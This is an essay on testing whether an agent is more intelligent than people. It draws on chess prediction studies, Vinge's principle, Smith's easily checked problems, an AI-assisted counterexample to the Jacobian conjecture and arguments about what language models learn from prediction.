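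The argument from memory is that working memory limits how many ideas a person can combine. If an explanation makes sense only when someone considers seven facts together, a person who can hold four in mind might never find it, unless she learns to treat several facts as one. In 1996 Yudkowsky proposed that a mind with enough computing power could group facts this way on a huge scale. Everything it had once needed effort to understand would become obvious, much as an adult knows that 7 × 8 is 56 while a young child has to count. It could then combine these larger units into thoughts that no human could hold.

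This is the best reason to think that a difference in quantity could become a difference in kind. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it was an open question whether truly new kinds of thought would appear, and said he had invented the concept in about thirty seconds. The argument also requires much more than a good memory for facts. Clara has memorized a library, but she can't combine more facts at once than she could before she read it.

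### What a thousandfold speed-up would change

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 facts about a disease and suspects that three of them together explain it. There are about 166 million groups of three, and checking one per second without a break would take more than five years. If she thought a thousand times faster, she could finish in under two days, which would make practical a search that nobody would otherwise attempt.

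If the explanation required seven facts, there would be about 1.9 × 10^17 groups, and even at the higher speed she would need about six million years to go through them all. She could succeed only by recognising which facts were worth combining.

Now suppose she has found a promising drug and needs a five-year trial to see whether it prevents the disease. Planning the trial and analysing the results would take her ten weeks at normal speed and less than two hours at the higher speed. The whole project would take about 260 weeks instead of 270, a saving of less than 4%, because she would still have to wait five years for the data.

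A mind can also have all the data but represent the problem in an unhelpful way. Suppose a chessboard has two opposite corners removed, and someone tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. They might try one arrangement after another. If each additional domino doubled the number of arrangements, a mind working a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more dominoes in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024.

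Someone who thinks about the colours can solve the puzzle in a minute. The two missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one black and one white square, so no arrangement can cover the board. The same argument applies to a board with a million squares on each side.

Speed could still help a person find this argument, because she could try different ways of looking at the puzzle as well as different arrangements, whereas a dog would not find it however long it had. An accelerated human would be in the dog's position only if the idea she needed was beyond any human mind. Nobody in these debates could give an example of such an idea, and it is hard to see how they could have recognised one.

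### Which advantages would matter?

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala used research on human experts to work out which advantages would help an AI most. He argued that expertise consists mainly of recognising familiar patterns, often without conscious thought, and mentally simulating what will happen in less familiar situations. An experienced firefighter may know at once what to do about a typical garage fire, but has to imagine how different harnesses would work before a difficult rescue.

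People can run only small mental simulations. The psychologist Gary Klein found that these usually involve about three causal factors and six steps, and suspected that limited working memory is the reason. The number of pairs of factors that might affect each other grows from three with three factors to 435 with 30. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, but Sotala expects that combining different kinds of model flexibly would take much more memory and computing power.

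A modest improvement might make a large difference. Sotala's main evidence is a forecasting tournament in which volunteers predicted political and economic events. The tournament used the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that happens scores 0.08. The best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for the others, and improved to 0.07 in the second. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. They had only a few hours a day to spend on many questions, so Sotala thinks they probably did not consider vastly more factors. That is a guess, and some of their advantage may have come from choosing better factors.

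An AI might also follow several lines of thought at once and share the results between them. Human teams do something similar, and in the tournament's first year they scored 0.05 to 0.10 better than individuals with similar training. But each member has to read the material separately, and the team can exchange ideas only as fast as its members can write and read.

Adding computer memory would not automatically provide these benefits. Sotala points out that giving a simulated human brain more RAM, the memory a computer uses to run programs, would not enlarge its working memory. People with better working memory may simply be better at separating relevant from irrelevant information, which could depend on how their brains are organised. If so, a larger working memory would be a better way of thinking, not just more storage. This would also help explain why working memory training has had so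 little effect on reasoning.

The ability to learn from less data would be especially valuable because it would reduce the number of examples a mind needs, whereas more speed would only let it get through the same examples sooner. Bostrom (2004) illustrates the difference with a fictional television interview with Albert, a dog whose brain scientists have enhanced. Albert explains that the upgrades gave him the capacity to learn, and that running on a fast computer then let him fit more than ten years of training into a month.

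Even an excellent learner needs feedback. Sotala cites a review that found that weather forecasters and chess masters have expertise, but stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform poorly. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts may never find out. Some events are also too chaotic to predict far ahead. Forecasts of world politics are reasonably accurate up to about a year in advance, but little better than chance after three to five years.

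These limits do not have to be the same for every mind. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until scientists developed a good theory of the atmosphere. Sotala also notes that human brains have limits unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, such as their energy consumption and the width of the birth canal. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these limits stopped evolution at the point where greater intelligence no longer helped. He concludes that an AI could substantially improve on human intelligence. The argument is convincing, although it can't show by how much.

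Finney believed that an average person would never discover general relativity, however long they thought about it. To test how much speed alone could do, Finney proposed giving such a person hard problems from Mensa's tests with no time limit. Success would show that extra time was enough for problems of that size. Failure would be harder to interpret, because people get bored and give up.

An examiner could use the same idea to compare people with a machine. Suppose the machine solves a problem in an hour, and a group of people get the same data, plenty of paper and a thousand hours each. If they solve it too, the machine may be only weakly superhuman on that problem. If none of them do, but they can follow the machine's solution, the machine has invented something they could understand but not invent.

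## Can a smarter agent be recognised by trying to predict it?

Giving people a thousand hours for every problem a machine solves would be a slow and expensive way to compare them. It might be quicker to ask people to predict what the machine will do. According to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, Vinge's principle says that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. In such domains, people should therefore fail to predict a machine that is smarter than they are. The principle is named after Vinge, a novelist who met the same difficulty when he tried to write about a character smarter than himself.

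### The argument from Deep Blue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* sets out the argument using chess. Suppose you could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position. You could then play as well as Deep Blue by always making the move you predicted. So if you are a weaker player, there must be positions in which you cannot predict its move. The same is true of its programmers, who gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a program that could beat them.

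The argument depends on three conditions. The domain must be too complex for the weaker player to play perfectly. The predictor must be right in every position, since someone who predicts nine moves out of ten may lose because of the tenth. The predictor must also have no more time or equipment than a player would have at the board.

Noughts and crosses fails the richness condition, because a child who knows the basic strategies can always draw. She may not know which of two equally good squares an opponent will choose, but she knows all the good moves and the result. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that this is true only while the opponent can affect nothing except the board. If it could also send messages, it might pay a bystander to punch her, and the game would be part of a much more complicated domain.

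If the world champion is in check and has only one legal reply, even a beginner can predict the move with certainty. Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, defines forced moves more broadly, to include any move where the next-best one would be catastrophic. Regan, a computer scientist who studies cheating in chess, works from the principle that the bigger the gap between the best move and the rest, the more likely a strong player is to find it. Deep Blue would therefore look predictable to almost anyone on a test full of forced moves.

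Finally, a person with a second copy of Deep Blue could predict the first machine's move by running the copy. She could also do the calculation by hand. Yudkowsky attributed a speed of two billion moves per second to Deep Blue, so if she checked one move per second, she would need about 63 years for each second of its computation. Either way, she would predict the move correctly without becoming a better chess player.

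When all the conditions hold, an agent plays no better than you if you can predict its move correctly in every position. But a failed prediction proves very little, because an agent can be unpredictable without playing better than you.

### Uncertain moves and a predictable result

A player who picks moves by rolling dice is also unpredictable, but loses nearly every game. Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each option is. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using your probabilities. You are equally uncertain about each program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

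Suppose you always assign a 5% probability to moves that look like blunders, in case Deep Blue has found something you missed. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue will play about two of them, and they will probably be real blunders. Deep Blue will play one only if its calculations show that the move works. So a surprising move should make you more pessimistic about your chances if Deep Blue played it, and more optimistic if RandomBlue did.

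As an agent becomes more capable, we become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they knew that those moves would lead towards a win.

Chess ratings put numbers on this. The Elo system predicts a player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, from the difference between two ratings:

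expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

An advantage of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of about 76%, close to the 75% in *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess program. An advantage of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 91%. Olson (2014), in *Chess tournament games and Elo ratings*, found that in real tournaments the higher-rated player's success rate levelled out at about 90%, even when the rating difference was larger. He suspected that some talented newcomers had ratings that were still too low. In 2012, for example, nine-year-old Awonder Liang beat the grandmaster Larry Kaufman.

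Over a match, the result becomes still easier to predict. If there are no draws, a player with a 400-point disadvantage has about one chance in 12,000 of winning a ten-game match. An observer could forecast the result from the ratings alone, without knowing the rules of chess. The exact sequence of moves, however, becomes harder to predict as the game goes on. Someone who guesses each move correctly 55% of the time has about one chance in 24 billion of guessing 40 in a row, if the guesses are independent.

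A predictable result does not prove intelligence. Nobody can predict the next number on a roulette wheel, but a casino can be confident of making money over a year. To tell a roulette wheel from the chess computer Deep Blue, an examiner can ask what would happen if random choices replaced the agent's own. The casino would still make money because the rules favour it, but most of Deep Blue's wins would disappear, so its choices must have produced them.

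### How often do weaker players match stronger ones?

According to the Deep Blue argument, a player who could predict a stronger player's moves would play those moves themselves. How often weaker players choose the same moves as stronger players is therefore a rough measure of how well they could predict those moves. The measure is rough because someone trying to predict a particular opponent could also take that opponent's habits into account.

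*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) compared human tournament moves with the first choice of Rybka 3, then one of the strongest chess programs. It left out the first eight moves of each game, which players often know by heart. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared chess engines with each other. It used versions of Stockfish weakened by limiting how many moves ahead they search, and versions of Leela from different stages of its training.

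| Weaker or similar player | Stronger or similar player | Same move |
|---|---|---|
| People rated 1900 | Rybka 3 | 45.0% |
| People rated 2300 | Rybka 3 | 50.3% |
| People rated 2700 | Rybka 3 | 56.3% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | Stockfish, depth 15 | 45% |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | Stockfish, depth 15 | 69% |
| Leela, early version (1000) | Leela, late version (3200) | 28% |
| Leela, later version (2700) | Leela, late version (3200) | 62% |

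The numbers beside Leela are its developers' internal ratings, which are not comparable with human ones.

Players of very different strengths match Rybka's moves at surprisingly similar rates. A player rated 2700 should score about 99% against one rated 1900, yet matches Rybka only 11 percentage points more often. Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka, at the setting they used, played at about 2650 to 2700. The best players in their sample were therefore about as strong as the program and still chose a different move 44% of the time.

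A low match rate between a predictor's moves and a player's can mean that the predictor is weaker, but it can also mean that the choice hardly mattered, because many chess positions have several good moves. If five moves are almost equally good, Regan and Haworth expect a player to choose each about 20% of the time. Two perfect players might then agree in only one such position out of five.

Similarity matters as well as strength. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a program called Maia to imitate amateurs. One version imitated players rated about 1100, well below the average on the website that supplied the games. It agreed with the late version of Leela 57% of the time, while Stockfish at depth 15, the strongest engine in the study, agreed with Leela only 47% of the time. Maia may have matched Leela better, despite being weak, because the two use the same kind of neural network.

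Strong players can also fail to predict weak ones. Stockfish chose the move that a human amateur had played 33 to 41% of the time, and Leela managed at most 46%. The comparison is a little unfair to these engines, because they were looking for the best move, not trying to imitate people. But even Maia-3, a new model designed to predict human moves, gets only 57.1% right (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026, *Chessformer*). An examiner who took unpredictability as a sign of superior intelligence would wrongly conclude that the amateurs were smarter than Stockfish.

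### Playing the predicted moves

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to carrying out the Deep Blue argument with machines in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They trained neural networks on Stockfish's evaluations of positions from ten million games. The networks then played the move they predicted Stockfish would rate highest, without searching ahead. The largest reached grandmaster level against people online, so prediction can produce strong play. But in a tournament between programs it was rated 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data. At that difference in rating, the network would score about 8.5% against Stockfish.

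A small difference in how often two networks match Stockfish's moves can accompany a large difference in strength. In a smaller experiment, one network learned to predict Stockfish's chosen move and got 56.7% right. Another learned to predict Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move, and its top choice matched Stockfish's 63.0% of the time. The second network was about 490 rating points stronger, enough to score 94% against the first. Part of its advantage came from having about 30 times as much training data. It had also learned how bad the alternatives were, so its mistakes were probably less serious.

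*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) shows how much depends on which moves a predictor gets right. Keren had two copies of Stockfish play each other at the level of a modest club player, a rating of about 1500, and let a full-strength copy choose a few of White's moves. Each average comes from a million games.

| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| Five moves at random points | 0.585 |
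| One well-timed move | 0.705 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 |

A predictor who is right about 95% of the moves in a 40-move game still gets two wrong, and those two could decide the game. The argument therefore depends on correct predictions in every position, and an average match rate is a poor substitute.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tries to turn Vinge's principle into a proof about superintelligence. He supposes that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict what specific actions a superintelligence will take, even if they know its goals.

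Being able to predict an agent's decisions implies equal intelligence only under the same conditions as the Deep Blue argument. In particular, the proof has to assume that people work out the decisions unaided. If a superintelligence published its plans every morning and always followed them, anyone who could read could predict and copy its decisions without being superintelligent. If it stopped publishing, they wouldn't know what to do next. A person who runs a copy of its program is in a similar position.

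With that assumption, the step is sound under a definition like Legg and Hutter's, which counts only what an agent achieves. A person who could work out every decision a superintelligence would make, in every situation and just as quickly, would achieve as much as it does. On Block's view, the step could still fail, because his lookup-table machine gives the right replies without being intelligent.

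An examiner also can't use the proof to work out how often predictions should fail. If nobody can predict every decision, people must get at least one wrong, but they might still predict 99% of the others. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible, and his proof sets no limit on how accurate it could be.

He does suggest, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. The chess results give this limited support. Within the Leela family, agreement with the strongest version fell steadily from 62% to 28% as the other version got weaker. But the comparison between Maia and Stockfish contradicts the rule, and people of very different strengths match Rybka's moves almost equally often. At best, the rule might work for agents that think in similar ways.

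### What an insect can predict about people

In a 1998 message to the Extropians email list, Hal Finney questioned the claim that we would understand a far more intelligent being no better than an insect understands us. Insects probably understand nothing in our sense, he wrote, but their instincts contain a simple model of the world that predicts fairly well what matters to them about people. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal that might be dangerous, and flies away. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived successfully alongside people for a very long time without being able to predict what anyone will say.

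Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some simple facts about posthumans, the transhumanists' term for beings that have gone beyond human limits, without understanding their thoughts. This is a good reply to the claim that we could know nothing about them, but it is less reassuring about how much we would know. Natural selection shaped the butterfly's instincts over millions of years of encounters with large animals, whereas we would have no such history with a superintelligence. The example also leaves out the insects that coped badly with people, because they did not survive.

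People have a different advantage, because they can reason from an agent's goals and the limits on its actions. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence's values would determine what the world eventually looked like, so anyone who knew those values could predict a good deal. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought the laws of physics would let us exclude some possibilities. Bostrom's method is like predicting that Deep Blue will win without knowing which moves it will make, and it works only if the observer is right about the agent's goals.

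Nielsen's method depends on knowing which laws are relevant. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century. They would understand a plan to cool a house with river water, but they wouldn't know enough physics to tell from the sketch that the machine would work, and might even call it impossible. Once the machine was running, they would notice that the room was cooler. People can recognise a result even if they can't predict or understand the method, provided they know what result to look for.

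An observer who doesn't know the goal can still find evidence of intelligence. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for, and infer that something intelligent designed the machine, though the machine itself might not be intelligent.

### A protocol for testing an agent

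To turn these ideas into an operational test, an examiner has to decide who predicts, what to score and what to compare it with. Suppose the agent is a chess program and the predictors are 20 club players. One possible procedure is:

1. The program plays 100 games against a fixed set of opponents. The predictors see each position but not the program's code, and have as much time as the program and no computer.
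2. Before each game, they give a probability that the program will win. Before each of its moves, they write down the move they expect and how likely they think it is.
3. The examiner leaves out memorised openings and forced moves, and counts a prediction as correct if it is as good as the move played.
4. The predictors then play 100 games against the same opponents, always choosing the move they would expect from the program.
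5. The program passes if it scores at least 75% and the predictors score no more than 50%.

With 100 games on each side, chance would typically shift the difference between the two scores by about 7 percentage points at most, so a gap of 25 points is very unlikely to be luck. The pass mark is a choice, and in rating terms it requires the program to be roughly 200 points stronger than people playing their best predictions of it.

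The move predictions need their own baselines. As Arbital notes, someone who gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% probability is perfectly calibrated but has predicted nothing useful. The examiner should check whether the predictors do better than that. The examiner should also check how often players of their strength would normally match a strong program in the same positions, which Regan and Haworth's model estimates from how much worse each move is than the best one. If the model predicts 500 matches in 1,000 positions and the predictors get 440, the shortfall is almost four times the typical chance variation of about 16. The program would be unusually hard for players of that strength to predict, though it might just have an unusual style.

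What counts as a match also affects the result. Course notes from the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 3* list several alternatives to matching an engine's first choice. One gives credit for any of the engine's top three moves, if it is no more than half a pawn worse than the best, and the notes recommend this as the best reflection of overall chess skill. All these measures need an engine at least as strong as the agent. If the agent plays better than every existing engine, a move marked as a mistake might be an improvement.

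The examiner should report easy and hard positions separately. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) point out that two players can have the same average match rate even if one plays worse in complicated positions and the other plays better. An ordinary player tends to do worse in difficult positions, while someone secretly consulting an engine may suddenly improve. In their simulations, a method that tracked the order of events caught cheats whose average match rate looked normal. Separating easy and hard positions would also show whether the predictors fail where the game is decided or only where several moves are equally good.

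In chess, forecasts are mostly unnecessary because an examiner can find out whether a program is better than 20 club players by having them play against it. Forecasts are more useful for tasks without an opponent or an agreed score for each step, such as running a business or planning an experiment. Observers could write down what they would do and what result they expect. If the agent repeatedly gets better results by means they had rejected, they have good evidence that it knows something they don't.

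### Would a one-game specialist pass?

Stockfish would easily pass the test, although it can only play chess. A calendar calculator could pass a similar test. Most spectators could not match the speed of Y.V., the expert who named the weekdays of up to 93 dates in a minute, but after watching him for a while they could predict that nearly all his answers would be right. With a printed calendar for the right year, they could predict each answer exactly. The test compares the agent with particular observers at a particular task, so it can detect a savant skill but cannot distinguish that skill from general intelligence.

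Specialists are much easier to predict outside their speciality. Yudkowsky notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. An examiner could therefore repeat the prediction test in ten unrelated domains, announced only on the day. If chess were one of them, observers would correctly predict that Stockfish would win at chess and achieve nothing in the other nine. They would expect a generally intelligent agent to get reasonable results in most of the domains, without knowing how it would get them.

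In a test across ten domains, the number of domains matters more than the predictions. A toddler is unpredictable in all ten and succeeds in none, so the examiner has to look at the results. The scores on these ten unfamiliar tasks directly show how broad the agent's ability is. The predictions add a check on whether the observers already knew how to do as well as the agent.

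## Does producing a smarter agent's answers prove intelligence?

An examiner who cannot predict a smarter agent can still ask whether a candidate produces the answers such an agent would give. Novelists try to produce such answers whenever they write about a genius. Vinge wanted to follow his story "Bookworm, Run!" with one about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes the editor John Campbell's letter rejecting a similar attempt: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

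Yudkowsky later turned this into a rule called Vinge's law, the literary counterpart of Vinge's principle. Under this law, a realistic character cannot be much smarter than the author, because the author has to think the character's thoughts before writing them down. If the law had no exceptions, anyone who could write a genius's answers would have to be nearly as smart as one, and the answers alone would be good evidence of intelligence.

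### How authors get round the law

Vinge advised authors to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children, in disguise or senile, so that the author never has to supply brilliant answers. Authors can also use shortcuts to supply them. The novelist Larry Niven observed that an author can spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, which makes the character look fast but doesn't give them a better kind of thinking. An author can put a rope in chapter two because the hero will need one in chapter ten, and can choose only puzzles that the hero can solve. The author also decides whether a plan works, whereas many plans that sound brilliant fail in real life. Yudkowsky thinks these methods let authors get more intelligence out of a character than they put in, but that authors must still put some in.

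A badly designed test has the same loopholes. A candidate who knows the questions in advance can spend months preparing an answer that seems instant, and one who chooses the questions can avoid subjects they are weak in. If judges mark a business plan by how clever it sounds, the test doesn't show whether the plan would make money.

### What Charlie Gordon should have noticed

In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, becomes a genius after an operation that scientists first tried on a mouse called Algernon. Charlie learns a lifetime's knowledge in a few weeks and discusses advanced mathematics, though readers never see any of the mathematics. Then Algernon sickens and dies, and Charlie works out that the procedure is flawed.

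In *Staring Into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky objected that a truly enhanced Charlie would have suspected a hidden drawback from the start. If such a simple change could make a brain more intelligent without a drawback, a mutation would probably have produced it long ago. The operation also worked on a mouse, so the same improvement must have failed to evolve in more than one species. Yudkowsky's general claim, which he named Algernon's Law, is that any simple enhancement of the human mind is "a net evolutionary disadvantage".

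This argument takes a few sentences and no jargon. Yudkowsky complained that fiction represents intelligence with technical language and gadgets, while real intelligence often looks simple once someone has explained it.

The criticism of the character is good, but Yudkowsky had read the ending, so he was using hindsight himself. The argument also gives Charlie reason for suspicion rather than a reliable prediction. On his own page about *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky notes that what benefits our genes does not necessarily benefit us, and that people could design combinations of changes that evolution would take eons to assemble. For example, an operation that made the brain use more energy might have been fatal in a prehistoric famine but would hardly matter to someone with plenty of food.

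Newton's law of gravity looks simple in hindsight. Teenagers learn it at school, yet nobody had found it before Newton. A person who writes it down today shows only that they have learned it. An answer they could not have got from anyone else would be much better evidence of intelligence, but the examiner may not know that answer and would then need another way to tell whether it is correct.

### Hard to find, easy to check

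Some problems, such as factoring a large number, have answers that are much easier to check than to find. In *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)*, Warren D. Smith (2006) proposed testing intelligence only with such problems.

Smith's test uses two computer programs. A problem generator uses random numbers to produce an endless series of problems, and a solution checker scores the answers. To test factoring, the generator could multiply two large primes and show the candidate only the product, so it doesn't need to be able to factor anything. An examiner can therefore set and mark problems that the examiner could never solve, which an author can't do for a character.

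The candidate collects points over a long series of problems without knowing how the generator works. Smith cared about how well a candidate eventually does, not how well it starts, because human babies are less competent than most newborn animals. He required quick checking so that a sceptic could not dispute the scores. He also wanted an annual contest, like the tournaments that had measured the progress of chess computers for decades.

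Smith argued that an entity able to answer every question of this kind would clearly be intelligent even if it could do nothing else, because it could find short proofs, physical theories and efficient programs that no human can find. This is more plausible than it may sound, because the skill would be much broader than a typical savant's. Any problem whose answers are quick to check can be translated into any of the problems that computer scientists call NP-complete, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would work for all of these problems. But no known method is fast on all of them. Real candidates are good at some kinds of problem and bad at others, as with a program that can factor numbers but can't solve mazes.

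One of Smith's theorems shows that no single test of his kind can be enough. An agent that does as well as possible on test U can be modified to answer wrongly whenever a problem arrives in a special format that U almost never uses. The modified agent still does very well on U, but it scores zero on a second test made up of problems in that format. Smith used this to reject Legg and Hutter's idea of a universal test. The agent is contrived, but savants naturally show much the same pattern, excelling on some tests and failing others.

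He also proved that a short program could eventually match any rival on every test of this kind by trying all possible programs and keeping whichever scored best. This blind search would therefore pass if the test had no time limit. The time it needs doubles with each extra bit in the rival's length, so matching a rival of only 100 bits could take about 10^30 trials.

### The Jacobian counterexample

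In July 2026, an AI model helped to find an answer of this kind. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false and posted a counterexample he had found with the company's language model Claude Fable 5. The general form of the conjecture dates from 1939.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that move points around using polynomials, which are expressions built by adding and multiplying. On a line, the rule 2x + 1 stretches everything by a factor of 2, and the rule (x − 1)/2 undoes it. The rule x² stretches some parts of the line more than others, and it cannot be undone because it sends both 3 and −3 to 9. In more dimensions, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures the stretching near each point. The conjecture was that if this number is the same everywhere and not zero, another polynomial rule can always undo the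 first.

Alpöge's counterexample turns three coordinates x, y and z into three new ones:

```
first:   (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
second:  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
third:   2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the rule sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0), so nothing can undo it. Anyone can check this with school arithmetic. For the second point, xy is −3/2, so the first new coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. Fable had been working during the World Cup final. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated the day after the final, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program.

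Finding the rule is harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) calculated that about 1,300 terms in the determinant have to cancel, while a polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to find the rule. Even the three polynomials together have only 360 coefficients. Trying just −1, 0 and 1 for each coefficient would mean checking about 10^172 rules, and would still miss this one, which contains 2x.

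Mathematicians soon made the counterexample look less miraculous. Tao's explanation starts from the fact that a product such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be split into one factor and a pair of factors in three ways. Multiplying the parts gives the same product each time, so multiplication sends three different starting points to one place. But if one of the starting points changes slightly, you can still tell which factor was the single one, so multiplication never sends points that are close together to the same place. The remaining difficulty is to make this work in ordinary three-dimensional space. Arno van den Essen later offered a simpler route to a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). He had published a book about the problem in 2000 but had not found a counterexample then.

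It is less clear how Fable found it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports mathematician Andrew Blumberg's view that the result mostly shows there are "a lot of polynomials", which are hard for humans to check unaided. Melissa Lee, in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, thought the difficulty lay in finding a good way through an enormous number of possibilities. She noted that Alpöge had not yet published how he prompted the model or what it wrote. Lee's description fits Tao's calculation better than Blumberg's does, because a search on this scale needs some idea of where to look. But Fable would get the same mark on a test like Smith's whether that idea was its own or Alpöge's.

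### General ability or only mathematical ability?

Fable could not have copied the counterexample, since nobody had published one. But finding it is not evidence of breadth, because a savant system that knew only about polynomials might in principle have found the same rule. Fable can also write essays and software, but we know that from seeing it do so, not from the counterexample.

The discovery also depended on someone choosing the question, which Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested to Alpöge. In Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London calls machines "abysmal" at asking their own questions, which he says are boring, obviously true or obviously false. If he is right, Fable lacked an important part of mathematical ability, and therefore of general ability. The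 ability to ask good questions is hard to test in Smith's way, because no program can quickly check whether a question is interesting. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* mentions that another model soon proposed a new conjecture to replace the old one, but mathematicians may need years to find out whether it is a good one.

Buzzard also thought that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. But four months later, in November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had produced with Claude. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consists of millions of lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it within a day.

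One of Smith's examples in 2006 was to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis less than 200 pages long. Alpöge's proof would take about 60,000 pages to write out, so it would fail Smith's test, although it settles the question. The page limit matters because a short proof usually requires someone to find the ideas that make most of the work unnecessary, and Alpöge guessed that most of his was unnecessary. Length also affects who can check the answer. Anyone with an hour can check the Jacobian counterexample, but people have to trust a computer for the Riemann proof.

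Several people extended the Jacobian result with AI help. The Next Web reports that developer Alexis Gallagher used GPT-5.6 to turn the single counterexample into an infinite family. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, then constructed examples in every higher dimension. Gao says that the main idea was his and that Fable gave some help with the proofs and writing. These cases show that AI can be useful at more than one stage of mathematical research, but they don't show ability outside mathematics.

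An examiner could test for wider ability by keeping Smith's format but asking the candidate to break a cipher, arrange a timetable, or design a bridge that can be tested in a simulator. A candidate that did well at all of these without special preparation would be hard to dismiss as a mathematical savant. The test would still leave out tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly, such as explaining a proverb to a child or judging whether a friend needs advice or sympathy.

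### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Some people doubt that a language model could give answers beyond human ability, because it learns from text that humans wrote. In 2023 Yudkowsky replied that GPTs, the models behind ChatGPT, are predictors, not imitators. In training, a model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training process then adjusts the model to raise the probability it assigns to the real next word.

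His best example uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The calculation takes an instant, but with a good method nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the text. A person can easily write a web page that lists codes, each followed by its text, by choosing the texts first. A model reading the page in order reaches each code before its text, so to predict the text it would have to work backwards from the code, which the writer could not do. The writer has therefore unintentionally built one of Smith's problem generators.

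Ordinary text can be hard to predict too. Scientists learn an experiment's results by running it, but a model has to predict them from the description of the method. It also has to predict each word of a verse as it comes, though the poet may have spent hours writing it. Yudkowsky also pointed out that predicting somebody's mistakes takes more ability than making them. An actress who knew a man well enough to predict his errors could reproduce them on stage without being as error-prone herself.

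These examples refute the claim that learning from human text must stop at the human level, but they don't show that a model will surpass it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a perfect predictor would be far smarter than a human, but thought the difficulty of perfect prediction was not very informative about models that are nowhere near it. An example from the same discussion is a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which might be harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, yet a player who picks at random still wins a third of the time. Similarly, lists of hashes are such a tiny part of the internet that a model could fail on every one of them and still be an excellent predictor on average.

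Another critic added that human brains constantly predict what they are about to see and hear, and that this task has no upper limit either. People have not become infinitely intelligent by doing it, because their brains have limited resources and use them where they help most. A model might likewise learn to predict common mistakes but not random ones. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to rebut the supposed ceiling. He agreed that it would be false to call the models' task harder in principle than the one humans evolved to do, although his original wording had suggested this.

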